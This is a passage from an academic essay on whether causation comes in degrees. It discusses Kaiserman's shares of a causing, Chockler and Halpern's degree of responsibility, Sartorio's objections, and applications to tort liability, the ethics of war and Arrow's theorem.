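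Kaiserman applies this to the drunk driver in the rainstorm. Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain. His formula for shares of a causing gives the drunkenness 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. The article printed these results the wrong way round, and *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) corrected them. If the crash does £10,000 of damage, the driver owes about £8,200. The victim bears the other £1,800, because no one is liable for the rain's share.

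His shares can also run opposite to degree of responsibility, as the case of Ned's bottle shows:

| | Either rock was enough | Both rocks were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each child's share of a causing | 1 | 1/2 |
| The most that Ned can recover from Suzy | $100 | $100 |

If either rock was enough, Kaiserman's formula makes each throw the whole of one causing, because each guaranteed the breaking by itself. If both were needed and the children were equally likely to throw, each throw is half of a single causing. A court that followed causal degree would therefore still have to choose which degree to follow. Joint and several liability avoids that choice by making each child liable for the full loss.

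The main objection to partial liability is that it can leave the victim with part of the loss. As Kit Barker and Jenny Steele describe the dispute in *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* (2015), supporters of joint and several liability insist that an innocent person should not bear any of a loss when solvent wrongdoers are provably responsible for it. Critics say that joint and several liability turns defendants who can pay into insurers for everyone else, and that the resulting premiums can drive important services off the market.

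Someone who believes in degrees of causal contribution can accept much of this objection. Whether Suzy or Ned should bear the loss when Billy can't pay depends on what is fair between a wrongdoer and an innocent owner, not on how much Suzy's throw contributed. A court can make Suzy pay Ned in full and still use degrees to decide how much she may claim from Billy if he ever has money.

The rainstorm is harder for Kaiserman, because the driver is the only wrongdoer. The driver could argue that drunkenness contributed only 82% to causing the crash. The victim can reply that there would have been no crash without the drunkenness, so the wrong caused the whole £10,000 of damage. Kaiserman distinguishes contributing more to an effect from causing a larger part of it, and the rain did not cause a separate part of the crash. He therefore needs a further principle to get from an 82% contribution to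 82% of the money, and corrective justice seems to support that principle only if we already think the driver caused less than the whole damage.

The driver's share also shrinks as we count more conditions, so each one a defence lawyer names, such as a worn tyre or a steep road, would reduce what the victim receives.

### The cigarette and the oil

Lawyers can also cut liability off entirely. In Hart and Honoré's example, B pours oil on the dying fire from A's cigarette. They hold that only B caused the forest fire, whether or not A meant to start one. In their view, a free and deliberate act like B's breaks the connection between the earlier act and the harm.

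Chockler and Halpern say the answer depends on what B would otherwise have done. If B would not have started a fire without seeing A's, A's act is a but-for cause with degree 1, not the 1/2 they give it.

They also say that A's act is not a cause if B would have started a fire anyway. To test this, let C be 1 if A throws the cigarette, O be 1 if B pours oil on A's fire, S be 1 if B starts his own fire, and F be 1 if the forest burns:

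O = C

S = ¬C

F = (C ∧ O) ∨ S

B used A's fire, so S is 0. If we hold S at 0 and remove the cigarette, the forest survives. A's act is therefore a cause here too, just as Suzy's throw is when Billy is ready to throw. Its degree is 1 under the original definition. Under the modified definition its degree is 1/2, because that count includes the variable we hold fixed. Chockler and Halpern's figure of 1/2 thus fits the case in which they say A is not a cause.

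So degree of responsibility can't explain why Hart and Honoré let A off. A's beliefs come closer to explaining it. Suppose that B would not have acted without A's fire, that the fire could not have spread without oil, and that A thought there was a 1% chance that somebody would pour oil on it. A's degree of blame is then 1/100. Kaiserman's shares give a similar result if we use the same probability and assume that oil on a small fire always burns the forest down. A's share is 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 1%, and B's is about 99%.

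Now suppose A sees B waiting with a can of oil, and there is a 90% chance that B will use it. A's degree of blame rises to 0.9 and A's share to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. On Hart and Honoré's view, A is still not a cause, because B's act is as deliberate as before.

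## Does causation itself come in degrees?

Kaiserman's shares and Chockler and Halpern's degrees differ on whether Suzy's throw is more of a cause when one rock is enough to break the bottle or when both are needed. Sartorio (2020) argues in *More of a Cause?* that causation only seems to have degrees. Her main reason is that measures conflict in this way.

The question is whether one event can be more of a cause of an outcome than another, not whether the outcome can be more or less caused. It concerns only actual causation. Baron and colleagues, who side with Sartorio, find it plausible that type causation has degrees, so that smoking could be a stronger cause of heart disease in the UK than obesity is.

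### Two pairs of assassins

*Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) describes two cases from the philosopher Sara Bernstein that give the simplest version of the puzzle. In one, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim, and either bullet is enough to kill. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. The puzzle is in which case each assassin contributes more to the death.

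Sartorio considers two criteria: how close a cause is to being necessary for the effect, and how close it is to being sufficient. The table gives one measure of each kind for Bernstein's cases and two others. In the last column, each of the other assassins is assumed to shoot with probability 1/2.

| Case | Necessity: degree of responsibility | Sufficiency: probability of death given one assassin's shot |
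|---|---|---|
| One assassin, whose bullet is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Two assassins, either bullet is enough | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three assassins, any bullet is enough | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two assassins, the death takes both bullets | 1 | 1/2 |

The two criteria rank Bernstein's cases in opposite orders. Sartorio's cases, as Demirtas restates them, have the same structure. In one, many shooters hit the victim at once, and any one of the bullets would have been fatal. In the other, a bird slows your bullet so that it can't kill by itself but also dislodges a boulder, and the bullet and the boulder together kill the victim.

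Sartorio argues that causal contributions have no degrees. If they did, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, these would sometimes conflict, and no principle could settle the conflict, which she finds unacceptable. In her example, you cook a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans are the larger ingredient, but any other beans would have done, while no other herb could have replaced the cilantro. It is therefore unclear which contributes more to the dish.

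According to *Does causation come in degrees?* (Chen, 2025), Sartorio calls it arbitrary and ad hoc to settle the conflict by weighting the two criteria equally. She finds it more plausible that meeting either criterion is enough to make an event a cause, in which case the criteria don't need to be weighted.

### Soldiers and civilians

Sartorio's argument matters for the ethics of war. Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and others hold that people can become liable to attack by contributing to an unjust threat, which means attacking them to stop the threat does not wrong them. But civilians contribute too, for example by voting for the war, writing in support of it or repairing equipment. McMahan and Fabre reply that most civilians contribute too little to be liable, which assumes that causal contributions come in degrees.

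Chen adapts one of Sartorio's examples to show how the criteria of necessity and sufficiency conflict. A soldier in an unjust invasion fires a shot that is enough to kill a civilian, but other soldiers would have killed the civilian anyway. A civilian engineer is the only person who can repair the army's electronic warfare system, but the repaired system doesn't kill anyone by itself. The soldier's act ranks higher on sufficiency and the engineer's on necessity.

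A cause's degree of responsibility depends on how close it is to being necessary for the outcome. Suppose ten soldiers' bullets hit a victim at once, any one of them would have been fatal, and the attack could not have happened without an engineer's repair. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, each soldier has degree 1/10 and the engineer has degree 1. If liability depended on this number, the engineer would be a more legitimate target than any of the soldiers, which is the opposite of what defenders of civilian immunity want.

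People who want to treat soldiers and civilians differently can support that view by measuring causal contribution by closeness to sufficiency, but they need a reason to prefer this measure that doesn't already assume civilians are immune. Sartorio concludes that they must look for a difference other than the size of the causal contributions.

### Explaining the appearance away

If causation has no degrees, we need to explain why it seems to have them. Baron and colleagues quote a case of Sartorio's in which three people, X, Y and Z, each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the lake, all of Y's evaporates, and all but one drop of Z's evaporates. X and Z are both causes of the pollution, and Y is not. But X seems to be much more of a cause than Z, and perhaps more culpable. Sartorio worries that without degrees of causal contribution, nothing would make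 X more culpable than Z.

All three did the same thing, so their conduct can't explain the difference. If they also had the same beliefs, each had the same degree of blame before acting. Someone who thinks luck should not affect culpability could therefore deny that X is more culpable, but X still seems to have done more to the lake.

Illari and colleagues say that Sartorio's general strategy, like that of Baron and colleagues, is to treat apparent degrees of causation as degrees of something else, such as blame, necessity, sufficiency or effort. In the lake example, the obvious candidate is the amount of pollution.

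Sartorio explains the bird case differently. According to Chen, she points out that no cause is sufficient by itself. An ordinary bullet also kills only under suitable conditions, so the bird and the boulder add a condition that we happen to notice. If we treat the falling boulder as part of the circumstances, your shot is just as sufficient in the bird case as in an ordinary shooting.

The sufficiency criterion has a serious problem, because whether a cause is sufficient depends on what we count as background. If we treat the second assassin's shot as part of the circumstances, the first assassin's shot is enough to kill even the hardy victim. To call the first shot only halfway sufficient, we have to treat the second as a rival cause rather than a background condition.

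### Should conflicting measures make us give up degrees?

Demirtas thinks Sartorio rejects degrees of causation too quickly, because theories can conflict without their subject being an illusion. Utilitarians and Kantians often disagree about which actions are right, but few people conclude that moral rightness is an illusion. Nor do people conclude that causation is an illusion when a simple but-for theory denies that either of two overdetermining shots is a cause and a theory based on energy transfer counts both.

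The comparison helps Demirtas only up to a point. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about a single question, and each side thinks the other is wrong. But someone can accept both columns of the table above, because a shot can be close to necessary and far from sufficient. Size may be a better comparison. If one suitcase is taller and another is heavier, there may be no answer to which is bigger overall. We still think size comes in degrees, but we learn to ask about height or weight instead.

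Demirtas also suggests that necessity and sufficiency might be parts of a single criterion, and cites a measure by Icard and colleagues that combines them. If each assassin shoots with probability p, their formula gives each shot p when either bullet is enough, and 1 − p + p² when both are needed. The second figure is higher by (1 − p)², so by this measure each assassin contributes more in the hardy victim's case unless p is 1. But Icard and colleagues designed the formula to predict people's judgments, and Sartorio thinks the judgments themselves may rest on an illusion.

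Demirtas answers some simpler objections more convincingly. One is that an event either is or isn't a cause. That is true, but a belief also either is or isn't justified, and beliefs can still be more or less justified. Another is that if several causes are all necessary and none is sufficient, they must be equal. Suppose a tank needs ten gallons of water, and Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three. Both were necessary, but Suzy still seems to have contributed more.

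Another objection to degrees of causation is moral. Suppose ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber, and it takes all ten of them. They all try as hard as they can, but one is a little stronger than the rest. If she contributed more, it may seem to follow that she deserves more praise, which is hard to accept. Demirtas replies that this follows only if praise is proportional to causal contribution, and we can reject that assumption while still holding that causation comes in degrees.

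Demirtas argues for degrees of causation on the grounds that denying them would make several common practices harder to explain. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, doctors look for the main cause of an illness, and a driver who is often late may want to know whether to blame the traffic or bad driving. Demirtas accepts that each practice may have another explanation, but thinks it simpler to explain them all by degrees of causation. That simplicity is doubtful given the different measures of degree, since the historian and the doctor might not be measuring the same thing.

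### Degrees that we can't always compare

Another possible reply is that causes have degrees, but we can't always compare them. Illari and colleagues report that Joshua Goh defends this "incommensurable" approach, which Sartorio had rejected.

The table of assassins shows how causation could come in degrees. We could call one contribution greater than another if it is at least as great by both criteria and greater by one. The lone assassin then contributes more than any of the others, and each of two assassins whose bullets were each enough to kill contributes more than each of three such assassins. But we can't rank the assassins who shot the hardy victim against either of those groups. Degrees of causation would then form a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. Unranked contributions are not tied, because slightly increasing one of them would not make it the greater.

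This reply faces two objections. First, it needs to explain why contributions are comparable in some cases and not in others, or it will look like a way to avoid the puzzle. Chen proposes that contributions are incomparable only when they differ along causal dimensions that have no common measure. Second, a partial ranking does not rank the soldier against the engineer. It can support civilian immunity only where civilians contribute less by every criterion, so defenders of immunity would still need another argument for the engineer.

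In *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023), Goh also attacks the other half of Sartorio's case, arguing that the resources she uses can't explain away most of the appearance that causation has degrees. In his example, Clement gets drunk on moonshine and a light beer, and it seems sensible to say that the moonshine was more a cause of his drunkenness. A defender of Sartorio could answer that the moonshine just supplied more of the alcohol. But that answer has to work for a wide range of cases, including ones with nothing like alcohol to measure.

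### Choosing sufficiency

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs try to settle the puzzle by asking what we want degrees of causation for. If we want them to help determine moral responsibility, they argue, we should use closeness to sufficiency. They set two requirements:

- Causes should not automatically get the same value just because they were all necessary. If ten units of chemicals will wipe out a species of fish, a company that dumps nine should count for more than one that dumps one.
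- Adding further independent causes should not reduce a cause's contribution. If each company dumps ten units, a company should be no less responsible with two others than with one.

Degree of responsibility fails both requirements. Both companies have degree 1 in the first example, and each company's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in the second. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs quote Michael Zimmerman's objection to the idea that responsibility shrinks as more people take part: "Just invite a few more friends to participate".

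They also have to explain why a voter in an 11–0 election seems less responsible than one in a 6–5 election. They suggest that behaviour seems more excusable when many others do the same. This may be true of polluters, but voters have done nothing that needs an excuse. This explanation also doesn't fit the team experiments well, where a player's blame depended on which teammate had succeeded, even when the number who failed was the same.

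Their treatment of the assassins is more persuasive. Each assassin contributes more when either bullet is enough to kill, but when the victim is hardy, each could have saved him by not shooting. They think failing to use this ability deserves blame beyond that for causal contribution, which explains why it is hard to say which assassins are more responsible overall. They also hold that only the ability to prevent the death matters, not how close someone came to having it, so the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 has no moral weight.

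Even if they are right, they have chosen a measure for one purpose. They describe their project as conceptual engineering, which means designing a concept to do a job. An engineer looking for a single point of failure would have good reason to choose necessity instead.

### Causing and contributing to a causing

Kaiserman uses the comparison with people around a tree to argue that causing has no degrees, but contributing to a causing does. Chen describes a similar comparison that Helen Beebee and Kaiserman make about a paper they wrote together. It would be odd to say that Beebee was more an author of it than Kaiserman, since each either was an author or wasn't, but she could have contributed more to writing it.

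The distinction depends on reading "x and y caused z" collectively. Baron and colleagues explain that if an orange and a banana are on a table, each is on the table, but if Alice and Bob surround a tree, neither surrounds it alone. On most theories, each cause caused the effect, just as each fruit is on the table. Kaiserman instead holds that the causes produce the effect together, as Alice and Bob surround the tree.

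This answers the complaint that "more of a cause" makes no sense, but it doesn't solve Sartorio's puzzle. She also describes causes as jointly producing an outcome, and she asks how much each one contributes. Kaiserman's formula treats the assassins like Suzy's and Billy's rocks, giving each a larger share when either bullet is enough, so it supports the sufficiency view.

Kaiserman doesn't claim that this is the only correct measure. In a passage that Baron and colleagues quote, he writes that, apart from their applications, "none of these measures is any 'better' than the others".

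### Can we do without degrees?

Baron and colleagues think this variety is a reason to drop degrees of causation. They don't object to a theory of causation that implies degrees, as Lewis's does, but they deny that this counts in its favour. They also doubt that people's ratings show an intuitive belief in degrees, although the evidence on that is mixed. They mainly dispute the argument that our moral, legal and scientific practices would be unreasonable if causation had no degrees.

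They first replace "was more of a cause of the pollution" with "caused more of the pollution". X is more culpable than Z because X caused nearly all of the pollution and Z caused one drop. Similarly, if one director's negligence costs a company a million dollars and another's costs it a hundred thousand, the first caused more of the losses that bankrupted it.

This works when the effect has parts, but a death or the extinction of a species has no parts, so we can't say that a company that dumped nine of the ten units caused nine tenths of the extinction. It did supply more of the poison, but we still need to explain why that makes it more responsible. A natural answer is that nine units came closer to being enough.

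Baron and colleagues' next argument applies to this answer. If x was more of a cause than y, something must explain why, such as x having come closer to being sufficient for the outcome. That same fact can explain the difference in responsibility directly, without degrees of causation. They call this "cutting out the middleman".

In their example, X leads three bullies, and neither Y nor Z would join in without X. They say that Y is closer than Z to being necessary for the bullying, which can make Y more culpable even if causation doesn't come in degrees. But as they describe the case, Y and Z are equally dispensable, because if either stayed out, the other would still join X. Under the original definition, the degree of responsibility is 1 for X and 1/2 for each of the others. The mistake doesn't affect the general argument, but if Y seems more culpable than Z, there must be another reason.

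Someone who thinks degrees of causation are basic would deny that anything else explains them. A more common reply is that a degree of causation might be the very feature that explains the responsibility. If heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, we can explain a burn by that motion, but the gas still has heat. Baron and colleagues accept that the same reasoning would let us replace causation itself with counterfactual dependence. So far, they claim only that we can do without degrees of causation, not that we should.

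They argue for this using the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose that A had the guiding idea but did almost no work, B spent the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. The others may owe A the most gratitude for the idea and also think that A should do the revisions. If someone asks who contributed more, we can ask, "More what?" The answer could be time, effort or ideas, but "more causing" would not help.

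Kaiserman's view that there are several kinds of degree seems to fit this example well. Baron and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why they are all degrees of *causation*. If causation is one thing, such as counterfactual dependence, closeness to sufficiency seems to measure something else. But a measure can be about causation without matching the analysis of what causation is. For instance, Chockler and Halpern's measure and Kaiserman's both give a positive score only to causes.

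### Combining the measures into one ranking

Baron and colleagues argue that the measures cannot be combined into an overall degree of causation. They start from the claim that overall degrees would have to put all the causes of an outcome in a single ranking, because we need such degrees to allocate responsibility. The ranking must be complete, so that for any two causes, either one ranks above the other or they are tied. It must also be transitive, so that if x is at least as much of a cause as y, and y as z, then x is at least as much of a cause as z.

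They then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It shows that when there are three or more options, no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted Domain:** the method works for every possible pattern of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every individual ranking puts x ahead of y, the overall ranking does too.
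- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** the overall order of x and y depends only on how those two stand in the individual rankings, not on how they compare with a third option.
- **No Dictator:** no single individual ranking always decides the overall one.

Baron and colleagues replace the people with dimensions of causal contribution, such as necessity and sufficiency, and the options with causes. They find all four conditions plausible for causes too, and conclude that causes have no overall ranking and that causation therefore doesn't come in degrees.

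The difficulty appears when we rank the three authors by how essential they were, how many hours they worked and how many words they wrote. Suppose one author ranks above another overall if they are ahead on at least two of these measures.

| Measure | Original order | Order if A works more hours than C |
|---|---|---|
| How essential | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Hours worked | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Words written | C, B, A | C, B, A |

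In the original order, C is ahead of both B and A, and B is ahead of A, so we get a complete ranking. After the change, A is ahead of C, C is ahead of B, and B is ahead of A, so there is no ranking. Arrow's theorem implies that any other method will also fail to produce a ranking for some pattern or violate one of the other conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out ranking the causes of a particular outcome.

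Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the options. Many measures of causal contribution give numbers, so we can avoid the theorem by averaging them. Averaging the two numbers for each assassin in the earlier table gives 1 for the lone assassin, 3/4 for each of Bernstein's four and 2/3 for each assassin in the group of three. Averaging works for any set of numbers, respects unanimity, ignores third parties and has no dictator.

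But averaging the two assumes that a half counts the same on both scales, and we could just as well have given necessity twice the weight. Sartorio called this equal weighting arbitrary. The real difficulty is therefore that we have no principled way to choose the weights, and Arrow's theorem adds little to her original puzzle.

### Does responsibility need a complete ranking?

The argument from aggregation also depends on the claim that degrees of causation are useful for responsibility only if they rank every pair of causes. But Baron and colleagues write that causal rankings must feed into overall rankings of responsibility "where those exist". If some pairs of people cannot be ranked by responsibility, a partial ranking of causes may be enough. We can convict both of the hardy victim's assassins of murder without deciding whether they are more responsible than the other pair. A partial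 ranking also gives the expected answer for X and Z in the lake, since X ranks above Z on any plausible measure.

Courts that divide damages need a definite share for each defendant. But they could choose a measure for that purpose, as Luo and colleagues do for smoking and asbestos, without assuming that it gives the overall degree of causation.

Baron and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would also rule out degrees of responsibility. They reply that there are many kinds of responsibility, including legal, moral and fiduciary, and that we don't generally combine them into one.

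This doesn't seem to be enough, because each kind has several dimensions of its own. In another version of the bankruptcy, the director who lost a million dollars was only mildly negligent, while the one who lost a hundred thousand was egregiously negligent. To decide who is more legally responsible, we have to weigh the size of the loss against the degree of negligence, and Arrow's conditions seem as plausible here as for causes. If the argument shows that causation has no degrees, it should also show that legal responsibility has none. But Baron and colleagues accept that legal responsibility has degrees and that it is reasonable to assign them.

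We could also use this reply to defend degrees of causation. If we can accept several kinds of responsibility without combining them, we can accept several kinds of causal degree too. Baron and colleagues compare "more of a cause" to "healthier", which also covers many dimensions, such as blood pressure and lung function. We can't rank everyone by health, but someone with only a mild cold is still healthier than someone with both a mild cold and pneumonia.

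### Low blood sugar on a Tuesday morning

Illari and colleagues agree that there are many measures and none is best for every purpose. But they argue that degrees need not be unique to be useful, especially in sciences with too many causes to consider at once. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 causal links, but doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

Their main example of actual causation is a person with type 1 diabetes whose blood sugar is low at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. The causes include the diabetes, exercise the day before, that morning's insulin and breakfast. Listing them all would not help the person prevent another episode. Population averages may not help either, because the same meal can have opposite effects on different people's blood sugar.

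Christopher Merck and Samantha Kleinberg's 2016 method measures how a meal or exercise affected the probability, timing and intensity of such an episode. The causes could rank differently on these measures. If exercise made an episode more likely and a small breakfast made it more severe, the person could decide whether to focus on preventing episodes or making them milder.

Illari and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on diet. Scientists disagree about how to define ultra-processed food and how to score a healthy diet, but still agree that a poor diet causes many chronic diseases. This agreement is about type causation, and about whether diet is a cause, so it supports degrees of actual causation only indirectly.

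They also cite experiments by Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh, in which people in 16 domains made better choices when they saw only the causal information a decision required than when they saw a complex causal model. With the most complex models, people did no better than with no information. These results support leaving out causes that don't matter to a decision, but we could leave them out without saying they were less of a cause.

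Baron and colleagues could accept the diabetes example too. The patient needs to know how much exercise changed the probability, timing or intensity of the episode, and can use those figures without calling any of them a degree of causation. Illari and colleagues therefore make a good case for measuring these quantities, but a weaker case that doing so measures causation itself.

They don't claim to have settled that further question. They say they are defending how people and scientists reason, not taking a metaphysical position. They also agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causality can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. The two sides would give the patient the same figures and disagree mainly about what to call them.

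### Where Chockler and Halpern's number fits

Philosophers on both sides treat Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility as a degree of causation. Demirtas cites it as a developed counterfactual measure of such degrees. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs say it corresponds to what they call "degree of causation", and criticise it as a measure of necessity.

But Chockler and Halpern's definition doesn't require causation to have degrees, because it starts from a yes-or-no verdict on whether the event was a cause. Someone who agrees with Sartorio can accept that each assassin has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when either bullet is enough to kill and 1 when both are needed. These values are correct because making one assassin's shot pivotal requires cancelling one other shot in the first case and none in the second. To conclude that the assassins in the second case were more of a cause, we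 would also have to assume that an event is more of a cause the fewer changes it needs to become pivotal. The definition doesn't depend on that assumption, and Sartorio's puzzle is a reason to doubt it.
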